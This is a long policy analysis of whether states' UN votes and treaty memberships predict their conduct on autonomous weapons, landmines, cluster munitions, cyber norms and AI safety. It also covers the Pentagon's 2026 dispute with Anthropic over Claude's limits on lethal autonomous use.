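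Plans for attack drones are much larger. The Replicator programme, announced in 2023, was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but reportedly delivered only hundreds by then. On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to Oliverio (2026), *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for establishing it, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

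Replicator is a reason not to count the command as a new capability until deliveries arrive. Still, creating a post for one of the country's most senior officers takes money and staff from other parts of the armed forces, so it is better evidence of intent than a vote.

The build-up began before the American vote changed from yes to no, and it continued afterwards. Replicator was already under way when the United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024, so it would have been wrong to forecast restraint from those votes.

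### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the defence department punished one of its suppliers, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, for keeping a limit on autonomous weapons. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The following dates are from the appeal court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

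| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | He gives Anthropic three days to accept it |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth declares Claude a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders Anthropic's products removed within 180 days |

Anthropic sued, and the courts reached different decisions on the measures Hegseth had taken against it under two laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the measures taken under one law, finding them to be unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. ABC News reported her ruling in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September an appeal court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The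 majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

In October, Anthropic asked the court to hear the case again. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree.

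None of this is evidence that Claude has ever controlled a weapon. Anthropic held that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the department may have wanted the freedom to decide more than it wanted that particular use. "Any lawful use" also leaves the department's directive in place, so a new autonomous weapon could still need senior review. But the department was willing to lose a major AI supplier to avoid a contractual limit stricter than the law, which is evidence of what it prefers.

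The order came only weeks after the United States first voted against the autonomous weapons resolution. In this case a no vote correctly signaled what would follow, probably because both decisions came from the same administration's dislike of outside limits on AI. An observer could have learned as much from the American delegation's speech about "centralized control" that autumn.

### China, India and South Korea

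There is no confirmed case of China using an autonomous weapon in combat, but it has not fought a major war since 1979. Its programme is large. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe plans to make the Wing Loong family of armed drones less dependent on a remote operator, and report that China and Russia both said they would begin a major automation of their forces in 2028–2030. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. Such a ban would still allow China to build the weapons and wait to use them. China's abstentions are reasonably consistent with that position, but also with several others.

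India bought the Harpy and a related munition, the Harop, from Israel, and makes simpler loitering munitions itself. It used loitering munitions against Pakistani air defences in May 2025, and its government later praised their effect on radars and missile systems. Neither side has disclosed whether operators chose each target. Six months after that use, India cast its first yes vote in the First Committee. Thailand's vote on cluster munitions also followed recent use in a border conflict. In 2024, India's military published a framework for testing whether its AI is trustworthy, but the framework does not ban any type of weapon.

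In the 2000s, South Korea developed a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, for its border with North Korea. It can detect intruders by itself. Reports have disagreed about whether it could also fire without approval, and South Korean officials have said that a person decides. Nobody has documented it shooting anyone. South Korea voted for the 2024 resolution, but in November 2018 it, Russia, Israel and the United States had told the Geneva talks that they would not support negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* reported those refusals and listed the four countries, along with China, as heavy investors in the technology.

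### European supporters

Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. Whether that is true depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. Its Brimstone missile, which Britain has supplied to Ukraine, can search a set area for armoured vehicles with its own radar. An official could say that a person chose the area and the type of target, but a campaigner could answer that no person chose which vehicle to hit.

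Germany's 2021 coalition government rejected lethal weapons that were completely outside human control, but this policy rules out very little that German industry is trying to sell. For example, the German company Helsing makes the HX-2, a strike drone designed to find its target again after jamming has cut its link. In February 2025 Helsing announced that it would build 6,000 for Ukraine. The company says that a person remains in charge of every critical decision, in which case the drone would comply with the policy.

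Estonia, which voted yes in 2023 and abstained a year later, is home to Milrem, which makes the THeMIS ground robot. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the THeMIS as capable of autonomous targeting and note that it is already in Ukraine. But the vehicles Ukraine received were largely for evacuating the wounded and clearing routes. A list of "autonomous weapons in use" can grow when it counts a model based on what its most heavily armed version could do.

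### Votes and weapons side by side

| State | Assembly vote, 2024 | Assembly vote, 2025 | Most autonomous system with good evidence | Combat use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No | No | Lancet (tracks targets) | Confirmed; independent target selection alleged for the V2U |
| Israel | Abstained | No | Harpy (selects radars) | Autonomous attacks unconfirmed; targeting software reported in Gaza |
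| United States | Yes | No | Phalanx (selects incoming missiles) | Reported, in defence of a ship |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Armed drones with growing autonomy | None confirmed |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Kargu-2 (can attack without a data link) | Deployed in Libya; autonomous attack unconfirmed |
| Ukraine | Abstained | Yes or absent | Drones with autonomous final approach | Confirmed; independent target selection reported in a few cases |
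| India | Abstained | Yes or absent | Harpy (selects radars) | Loitering munitions used in 2025; mode undisclosed |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes or absent | SGR-A1 (detects intruders) | None confirmed |
| Britain | Yes | Yes or absent | Brimstone (can search an area) | Missile used; search mode unclear |
| Germany | Yes | Yes or absent | HX-2, made by a German company | None by Germany; ordered for Ukraine |

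People who follow these votes often say that the states voting no or abstaining are the ones building the weapons, and there is some support for this. In a statement on an earlier opinion poll, Stop Killer Robots named Russia, Britain, the United States, China and Israel as the five countries most active in developing and testing weapons with decreasing human control. In December 2024, three of these five voted no or abstained, compared with 18 of the 184 states that voted overall (about 10%). A year later, four of the five did so, compared with 13 of 177 overall (7%).

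The match improved in 2025 only because the United States changed its vote, without any comparable change in what it was building. The list also comes from a campaign that may have noticed its opponents' programmes first. A no vote or an abstention is also a poor sign that a state has such a programme, since Fiji, Nicaragua and Burundi have each abstained or voted no without being known to make or buy advanced autonomous weapons.

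Britain, Germany, South Korea and the United States all voted yes in 2024 with the systems described above in service or in production, so a yes vote does not mean that a state is holding back. The same is true of more countries if defensive systems are included. In 2015 the researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with such systems. Even if all 18 states that voted no or abstained in 2024 were on their list, at least 12 others on it must have voted yes or missed the vote.

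In most of the cases above, a person seems to choose the target. As far as anyone can tell, the same is true of most Russian, Turkish and Israeli strikes. Outsiders therefore can't see whether yes-voters, who also buy these weapons, give the software less freedom than other states do.

### Which states support a ban?

The political scientist Ondřej Rosendorf studied the question statistically before the Assembly voted on it. His article *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021) treats support for a ban as a response to a military innovation that governments anticipate. On this account, a government's position should depend partly on whether it expects the weapon to help or harm it. Governments that expect to benefit should be the hardest to persuade to support a ban.

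Rosendorf concluded that there was an "asymmetry in preferences" between states. In a passage recorded by Altmetric, which tracks online discussion of research, he warned that getting Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States to take part would be "exceedingly difficult" if campaigners kept insisting on prohibition.

At first, this was only moderately accurate as a forecast of votes. In 2023, Russia voted no and Israel abstained, but the United States and South Korea voted yes, as they did again in 2024. By 2025, all of his four states except South Korea were voting no.

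He was writing about support for a ban, however, which the resolutions did not propose. He did much better when judged by the treaty talks. The United States opposed a treaty even while it voted yes, and in November 2026 it and Russia put up the strongest resistance in Geneva. The four governments he named were also the four that had refused treaty negotiations in 2018. A forecaster who relied on those refusals and ignored the Assembly votes of 2023 and 2024 would have been right about the United States throughout.

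The states most active in the talks show some sign of the same asymmetry. Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for the campaign, counted 26 countries that spoke five or more times at the Geneva session of March 2026. Thirteen, or 50%, had expressed support for a binding instrument, compared with 130 of all 193 UN members, or 67%. The gap is weak evidence because speaking often is a crude measure of having something at stake. Austria, for example, spoke more than the United States did.

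### Arming until there is a rule

A government that votes for talks while buying the weapons can argue that no rule exists yet, and that until one does, holding back would only leave its soldiers facing an enemy that has accepted no limits. Ukraine can make this argument most strongly, because Russia has voted no every year and sends target-tracking munitions across the front daily.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it implies that a state arming only because there is no rule should want one and help negotiate it when a real chance arrives. Outsiders can check whether the state helps.

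The Geneva conference of November 2026 was such a chance. Yes-voters including Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand proposed negotiations there. Britain, France and Germany resisted being bound, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, which summarises a Guardian report. The summary is too short to show whether they wanted to keep the weapons, or objected to the timing or to a treaty that Russia would never join. Even so, it is harder after that week for Britain and Germany to argue that they are only waiting for a rule.

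Waiting also changes which rules are possible. Chesterman observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathize with its cause. He compares this with NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, which some lawyers defended as illegal but legitimate, and which Russia later cited to justify annexing Crimea. A government that said nothing about Ukrainian drones will find it awkward to condemn an army it dislikes for using the same software.

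## How well did the votes predict conduct, and do commitments change it?

Among states that could have used landmines or cluster munitions, knowing how a state voted would barely have improved a forecast of whether it used them. For cyber norms and autonomous weapons, nobody can yet give a useful estimate of how well votes predict conduct. Ratifying a treaty is a better predictor than voting for one, but scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether treaties restrain the states that join them or mostly attract states that were already restrained.

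### The four cases side by side

The table covers only at-risk states and excludes those, such as Myanmar, whose votes do not represent the views of the people who control the weapons. The rows for yes-voters, abstainers and no-voters give the number of states in each group that engaged in the conduct.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Cyber norms | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote (yes-no-abstain) | Assembly 2024: 173-1-14 | Committee 2025: 131-2-41 | Assembly 2015: no vote taken; 2018: 119-46-14 | Assembly 2024: 166-3-15 |
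| At-risk states | 9 | 17 | 8 | 10 |
| Conduct | New use | Confirmed use | Disrupting another country's services | Having or making systems with some autonomy |
| Yes-voters | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 (2018) | 4 of 4 |
| Abstainers | 2 of 5 | 2 of 12 | None in the group | 5 of 5 |
| No-voters | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 to 3 of 4 (2018) | 1 of 1 |
| Evidence of conduct | Fair | Good, with some open accusations | Poor and lopsided | Good on possession, very poor on use |
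| Likelihood ratio of a yes vote for restraint | 1.6 | 0.6 | No usable figure | No usable figure |

Judging by the landmine ratio, a yes vote is mildly reassuring about a state's conduct, but judging by the cluster munition ratio, it is mildly worrying. The geometric mean of the two ratios is almost exactly 1, the value expected if votes did not predict conduct.

These estimates are very uncertain. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 12 for landmines and 0.07 to 5 for cluster munitions. Combining the cases helps less than it might seem to, because seven states (China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and Ukraine) are in both groups. The data can't rule out that a yes vote from an armed state predicts its conduct quite well, but they give no reason to believe that it does.

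Abstaining or voting no is no more informative than voting yes. It multiplies the odds that a state will use the weapon by 1.25 for landmines and by about 0.9 for cluster munitions. Russia cast two of the three no votes in the table, so their stronger association with use mostly reflects Russia's conduct.

The cyber case has no usable figure because every state accepted the 2015 norms and the 2018 vote was about who should run the talks.

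The ten states voted differently on autonomous weapons but showed no visible difference in conduct. They were all included because they have or make relevant systems, and outsiders can't see how much freedom each state gives the software. It will be possible to calculate a ratio only if investigators find a reliable way to tell which mode a weapon was in, or if governments open their records.

Bigger datasets of votes exist, but they do not fill this gap, because some researchers treat the vote itself as the conduct. In *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, Dothan, Kovac and Spruk collected 188 resolutions on violations of international law from 1946 to 2023 and scored a vote in favour as compliance. They found that democracies are more likely to condemn a violator whose institutions differ from their own, and that non-democracies show no such pattern. That helps explain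 votes, but a government can condemn another state's invasion without giving up anything itself. Their model predicts about two thirds of votes correctly, but always guessing yes would do nearly as well, since 62% of the votes were in favour.

### Did the 2024 abstentions give warning of the landmine exits?

Votes on one weapon might still predict conduct with another. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland abstained on autonomous weapons in December 2024, and within nine months all four had given notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. Finland left too, but Human Rights Watch does not list it among the three opponents or 15 abstainers, so it must have voted yes or been one of the nine states that missed the vote.

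At the time, 160 UN members belonged to the landmine treaty.

| Vote on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Later left the landmine treaty | Stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 4 (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland) | 5 (Fiji, Nicaragua, Romania, Türkiye, Ukraine) |
| Voted yes or no, or missed the vote | 1 (Finland) | 150 |

Four of the five members that left had abstained (80%), compared with five of the 155 that stayed (3%). The likelihood ratio is about 25, far higher than for any vote on landmines or cluster munitions. Knowing that a member had abstained would have raised the estimated chance of its leaving from 3% to 44%.

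Coincidence is not a plausible explanation. If five of the 160 members had left at random, the chance that at least four would be abstainers is about 1 in 43,000. Even a search through a hundred votes would be unlikely to find a pattern this strong by chance.

But abstaining was mostly a sign that a state bordered Russia. Among the seven treaty members that border Russia (again leaving out Belarus), four of the five that left had abstained, as had one of the two that stayed (Ukraine abstained and Norway did not). The ratio falls to 1.6. A forecaster who already knew which members border Russia would have learned very little from the vote, and would have had no reason to expect Finland to stay.

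The timing also makes it hard to read the abstentions as a first sign of rearmament. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the departing states cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But they had voted yes on autonomous weapons in 2023, well after the invasion, and several of them probably abstained a year later because of the New York consultations.

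Better clues than the abstentions were available that autumn. Lithuania had already decided to leave the cluster munition convention. ICBL reports that in November 2024 a group of Finnish lawmakers and former defence and foreign affairs officials launched an initiative urging Finland to quit the landmine treaty. Finland was the only state to leave that treaty that had not abstained.

The signal was found in hindsight, so it would deserve more trust if it also predicted later exits, but so far it hasn't. Fiji, Nicaragua, Romania and Türkiye abstained in 2024 and were free to leave, but none had done so two years later. ABC News reported 162 members in November 2026, which is consistent with the five exits and Lebanon's accession. An exit by Nicaragua would support the signal much more than one by Romania, whose closeness to the war would explain its exit just as well.

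### Easy promises and hard ones

Commitments might change what states do even if votes don't predict it. The best-known reason for doubt comes from a 1996 paper by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They were answering what they called the managerial school, which had noticed that states keep most of their treaty promises with little enforcement. Members of that school, such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that states usually mean to comply and fail mainly because rules are unclear or because they lack money and skills. They therefore thought that helping states comply works better than punishing them.

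Downs and his co-authors replied that states may comply so well because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They defined an agreement's depth as how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger enforcement to last.

The earlier calculation with the chance of being caught (p) and the penalty (k) shows why. If breaking a rule is worth g to a state, it keeps the rule as long as

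p × k > g

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the expected penalty is 1. If g is 0.5, every state keeps the rule, and an observer might conclude that light enforcement is enough. But if a deeper rule raises g to 4, the same enforcement deters no state, so perfect compliance with the first rule is no evidence that states would comply with the second.

The landmine treaty provides examples for both sides. ICBL found that 26 of the 32 countries with current clearance deadlines had been working for at least 20 years, twice the time the treaty originally allowed. Most of them need money and equipment, so a penalty would not help them clear mines. Greece, which missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpile, began sending mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the process stalled in 2025. These failures look like the ones the managerial school describes, but the five exits do not. Those governments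 understood the rule and were able to follow it, but decided it was no longer worth following.

Finland shows that a treaty's depth can change while its text stays the same. After joining the mine ban treaty in 2012, Finland destroyed about a million mines, when an invasion seemed remote. Its forces now want to buy a million from Finnish manufacturers for roughly 100 million euros, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). The army started preparing the purchase as soon as Finland's withdrawal from the treaty took effect in January 2026. About half a dozen companies could make the mines, but Finland has not signed any contracts for purely domestic production, which it hopes to start in 2028.

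Finland's government announced in April 2025 that it would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it plans to wait about three years for Finnish-made mines. That delay is evidence that the treaty affected Finland's arsenal, since without it Finland would probably have kept much of its old stock. A state that abandons a commitment can still lack the weapon for years because its stocks are gone and its factories have closed.

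The weak point in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument is that an agreement's depth is hard to measure. Depth depends on what a state would have done without the agreement, and nobody can observe that, so a critic who sees good compliance can always call the agreement shallow. The argument is more useful in advance, when analysts can ask what a text would force a government to stop doing. The UN resolutions on autonomous weapons don't force any government to stop doing anything.

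### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

The most careful debate about selection concerned monetary rules rather than weapons. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, a country promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. New members could put off accepting this duty indefinitely, so for decades some members were bound and others weren't, which made the article a convenient test.

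In a 2000 study, Beth Simmons compared the two groups over roughly three decades. Countries that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments, even after she allowed for differences in their economies and politics. She concluded that the legal commitment itself had an effect, partly because governments that broke it would damage their reputation with investors.

Jana von Stein disputed this in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). An invented example illustrates her objection. Suppose that 50 of 100 countries are inclined towards open payments and 50 are not. With or without the treaty, 90% of the inclined countries keep payments open, as do 30% of the others. Forty of the inclined countries join the treaty, and ten of the others do.

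| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined towards open payments | 40, of which 36 open | 10, of which 9 open |
| Not inclined | 10, of which 3 open | 40, of which 12 open |
| Share keeping payments open | 78% | 42% |

Members do better by 36 percentage points, although the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour. If researchers could see which countries were already inclined to comply, they could compare members and non-members with the same inclination, and the gap would vanish. Von Stein argued that they often can't, because political will doesn't appear in economic statistics. Her statistical model estimates the decision to join and later conduct together, and allows hidden factors to influence both. With those factors included, she found that the commitment itself did little to constrain states.

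Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same journal. They accepted that selection was a problem but argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so showing that it does one doesn't rule out the other. They also objected that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors were distributed. They instead used matching, pairing countries that had accepted the article with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect.

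Neither method settles whether treaties change conduct or only screen for states that would have complied anyway. Matching makes countries alike only in ways that researchers have measured, so it cannot rule out differences in political will. Von Stein's model accounts for unmeasured factors, but its results depend on assumptions that nobody can check. The dispute matters less to forecasters, who can use a treaty to predict conduct even if it only screens, than to diplomats who want to recruit reluctant states. If a treaty only screens, pressing those states to join would not change their conduct.

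Selection can also hide an effect. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* notes that some countries ratify human rights treaties with no intention of keeping them, perhaps to join an international organisation or avoid criticism. These countries lower the members' average and can make a useful treaty appear ineffective. To estimate what would have happened without ratification, the paper uses a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries whose combined earlier record closely matches that of the country under study. It describes this as the first use of the method on a human rights treaty. Simmons had earlier found a weak improvement in measles vaccination after countries ratified the same convention, but none in vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

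Child vaccination rates are available for nearly every country and year, but treaty members lay mines so rarely that a synthetic control would have almost nothing to match. Researchers studying the weapons treaties therefore have to rely on the histories of a few countries.

### When the enemy has ratified too

James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) tested whether ratifying a treaty changes how states behave in war, where the temptation to break rules is greatest. Morrow scored how each side in the interstate wars of the twentieth century treated its opponent on subjects such as prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing and chemical weapons. He also used the scores to test whether one side's violations followed the other's.

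He found that reciprocity was the main force behind compliance. Armies tended to observe or break a rule depending on what their enemy did, especially where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification by itself appeared to restrain democracies but not other governments. Compliance was better for chemical weapons, which commanders control centrally, than for the treatment of civilians, where individual soldiers can break the rules without orders.

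Morrow's result suggests looking at pairs of enemies instead of single states. Ukraine had ratified the landmine ban and Russia had not, so the treaty gave neither side any reason to expect restraint from the other. Morrow's theory predicts a breakdown in this situation, and Ukraine's mine use fits that prediction.

Thailand and Cambodia, which fought each other in July 2025, both belong to the landmine treaty, and neither belongs to the cluster munition convention. Researchers have confirmed that cluster munitions were used in that conflict but have not confirmed who laid the mines. This is only weak support for Morrow. ICBL reports that Thailand says its troops recovered 18 antipersonnel mines, two of them already in the ground, from a position Cambodian forces had occupied. If investigators confirm that Cambodia laid new mines, both weapons will have been used in the conflict and joint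 ratification will have made no visible difference.

### What 224 evaluations found

People can choose the individual study that suits them, so Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to collect every study of treaties' effects. Their review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), took ten years. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. They statistically combined the results of the 82 better-designed studies.

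Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other fields, including human rights and security, the team found no reliable benefit. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties in those fields more effective. Enforcement was the only feature negotiators control that showed this potential.

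This fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument quite well. Trade has built-in enforcement, because a country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs. Simmons and von Stein were disagreeing about Article VIII, which belongs to the field where treaties work best, so even if Simmons is right, her result may not carry over to landmines.

The review is still limited evidence about weapons bans. It could include only treaties that somebody had evaluated, out of more than 250,000. It also measures whether treaties achieved their aims, which is a harder test than whether members complied. Every member of the cluster munition convention could comply while casualties rose because Russia and Ukraine, which are not members, used the weapons. A few treaties could also work well even if the review found no effect across many different ones.

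Even if enforcement helps, negotiators may worry that it will deter governments from joining. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in a database of 128 arms control agreements, comparing the number of verification mechanisms in each agreement with the share of signatories that had never ratified it. Agreements with more mechanisms had a slightly smaller share of signatories that never ratified, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. Whether an agreement had procedures for disputes and compliance made no clear difference either.

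That is mildly encouraging, but it covers only governments that signed. A state put off by inspections might never sign, and so would not count towards the gap. The states that matter most for landmines and cluster munitions, including Russia, China and India, never signed either ban.

### The case for slow effects

Supporters of weapons bans reasonably object that researchers are looking over too short a period and at the wrong states. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) that a norm spreads slowly at first and then quickly, usually after about a third of states have adopted it. Their examples included the landmine ban, which around 60 states supported by May 1997. Twice as many signed the treaty that December. They also argued that officials eventually follow the norm out of habit. Comparing one year's votes with the next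 year's conduct would miss nearly all of this.

Some of the best evidence comes from companies in Singapore and the United States, which joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions convention. Singapore's ST Engineering, which Norway's state pension fund had excluded over landmines in 2002, said in 2015 that it no longer made antipersonnel mines or cluster munitions. A year later Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, said it would stop, citing falling orders and a political climate that made foreign sales difficult. Belgium had banned investment in cluster munition producers in 2007, before the convention existed. No vote by the Singaporean or American government would have predicted the two companies' decisions.

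Military procurement changed as well. In 2008, soon after states adopted the cluster munition convention, the American defence department decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their explosives unexploded. More than 50 countries once produced antipersonnel mines, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines now lists 12 that produce them or have not ruled out doing so.

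These effects can be undone. The defence department dropped its 1% deadline in 2017, a year before it was due, and in 2025 the United States ordered new cluster munitions from an Israeli manufacturer. Mine production may also have declined only because armies lost interest, and the evidence since demand returned in eastern Europe in 2022 is mixed. Five members that border Russia have gone back to mines, but no member without such a border has.

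If stigma restrains states, the five states that left the treaty should have faced serious consequences. ICBL counted at least 22 members that expressed deep concern about the withdrawals, and 101 Nobel laureates warned of the danger to civilians. But ICBL called the public reaction of other members "relatively muted", and none of the five appears to have lost aid, trade or military support. Allies who depend on Finland and Poland to defend NATO's border had little desire to punish them.

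Jan Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, accepts that campaigners and like-minded governments explain how these treaties came about, but argues that global persuasion can't explain why states responded so differently. All states heard the same arguments from the same campaigners, so the variation must come from something about the states themselves.

Hoffman's review partly supports the norms view. Where treaties did work, his team found signs that they worked by changing expectations and habits rather than through slower legal processes. Stigma may well matter, but that doesn't justify waiting indefinitely for it to have an effect. Anyone who expects slow effects should say in advance what ought to happen and by when, such as a fall in the number of producers within ten years. Without such a prediction, no record of conduct could count against their view.

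### Better predictors than votes

Karlas compared states' ratification of three treaties: the CCW, the landmine ban and the cluster munition convention. He used survival analysis, which tracks the time from a treaty's opening until each state joins and estimates how a state's characteristics raise or lower its chance of joining at any point. The analysis can include states that haven't joined, because the length of time they have gone without joining is known.

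When Karlas did his study, 164 of the 197 eligible states had joined the landmine ban, 125 the CCW and 110 the cluster munition convention. He argues that democracies join sooner, as do states in regions where most others have joined, and that an insecure environment delays or prevents joining. How much a state would lose by giving up a particular weapon can strengthen or weaken each of these influences. *Regulating Conflict*, a similar study of the Geneva Conventions and their later protocols, finds that formative events in a country's past also play a role.

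Karlas studied why states join the treaty, but two of his factors also help explain the exits of 2025. The five states that left all faced a growing threat, and they acted as a region. According to ICBL, all 27 EU members and 31 of NATO's 32 belonged to the treaty before the exits, compared with six of the ten members of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. The exits reduced the EU and NATO figures to 22 and 26. Democracy would have been a misleading predictor of the exits, since all five states are democracies.

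Alliances are harder to use as a predictor. NATO members were more likely to join the landmine ban, but membership may also have made leaving it safer, because allies were unlikely to object for long. Membership also doesn't explain why Poland left the ban and Portugal stayed, since both are in NATO.

Votes are a poor substitute for ratification for predicting what states do. The table compares the support each of four treaties received in the Assembly with the number of states it binds.

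| Treaty | Yes votes | Parties | Yes votes from non-parties (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban (2024 vote) | 173 | 160 | 13 |
| Cluster munition convention (2025 vote) | 138 | 112 | 26 |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2025 vote) | 153 | 118 | 35 |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2025 vote) | 119 | 74 | 45 |

The vote on the Arms Trade Treaty comes from Reaching Critical Will, and its number of parties from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who count 143 signatories, 25 of which have not ratified. They see signing as an easy way to signal to other governments, and ratifying as a slower step that needs domestic support. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. In 2019, President Trump announced that he was withdrawing the American signature from the Arms Trade Treaty.

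Their data don't test their conclusion that domestic politics explains who ratifies. They ruled out some features of treaty design, then turned to earlier research and individual cases. "Domestic politics" is also broad enough to explain almost any outcome after the fact. It is a usable predictor only when narrowed to something specific, such as whether one party can block a treaty or whether an election is due before ratification.

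National law should strengthen ratification, because it gives prosecutors and courts a reason to act when a government breaks its commitment. ICBL reports that more than 50 members of the landmine treaty have not passed adequate laws to carry it out. Nobody seems to have tested whether those members behave worse. Law is weak protection once a large majority wants to leave a treaty, as Lithuania's exit from the cluster munition convention showed.

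Knowing which states have a weapon narrows the list of possible users, as long as imports count as well as domestic production. A list of producers would have included four of the five governments that recently laid landmines, but only three of the five that used cluster munitions. Among the cluster munition users, it would have missed Thailand, as well as Ukraine, which the United States supplied.

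Being at war predicted use much better than voting did. Of the 17 at-risk states in the cluster munition comparison, seven fought another state's forces between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine and the United States. Four of the seven are confirmed users, and none of the other ten is. The odds that a state was a confirmed user were therefore about 4.3 times as high among the states at war (4 to 3) as in the whole group (4 to 13). The other three states at war (Israel, Pakistan and the United States) are the only ones in the group that face unproven accusations. None of the seven belongs to the convention.

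Part of this is true almost by definition, because armies seldom bomb anyone in peacetime. Months or years ahead, a forecaster also knows how a state voted but has to guess whether it will be at war. In November 2024 that guess would have been easy to make about Russia and Ukraine and much harder about Thailand.

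## What have states promised about AI safety, and what have they done since?

Governments have mostly kept their promises to study advanced AI and to set up institutes that test it. In 2024, 27 governments also said they would work on limits for severe risks, but there is still no agreement on them. Whether a state signs a declaration has been a poor predictor of whether it acts. The United States did not join major declarations in 2025 and 2026, but its testing institute reached agreements with three more developers in that time.

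For AI safety, the states worth forecasting are those where companies train the most capable models, known as frontier models, just as for weapons they were the states that could use them. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a UN report summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A promise that neither country makes therefore doesn't cover most of the activity it is about, unless the companies make it themselves.

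### What the UN texts ask of states

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, by consensus on 21 March 2024 (Wang, *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*, 2026). The United States proposed it. The resolution encourages states to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy and to help poorer countries benefit from it. Its strongest passage calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. States judge their own systems and do not have to report whether they have complied.

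China followed that July with a resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Both texts cover only civilian uses, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. The Assembly also adopted the Chinese text by consensus, so there are no votes to compare.

In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution creating a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting on AI governance, the Global Dialogue. The resolution gave duties to the UN but asked almost nothing of member states. The European Union's speaker was pleased that this resolution, too, had passed by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

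The consensus lasted less than six months. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports a vote of 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Another 72 states did not vote, perhaps because few delegations expect a roll call on an appointment.

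The same American administration was in office when states approved the panel by consensus. As with the small arms resolution, nothing in the earlier record pointed to the objection.

The UN has done what the 2025 resolution required. The panel presented its first report in July 2026, at the first Dialogue in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In the report, the panel warns that methods for controlling AI agents are falling behind what the agents can do. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend any policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

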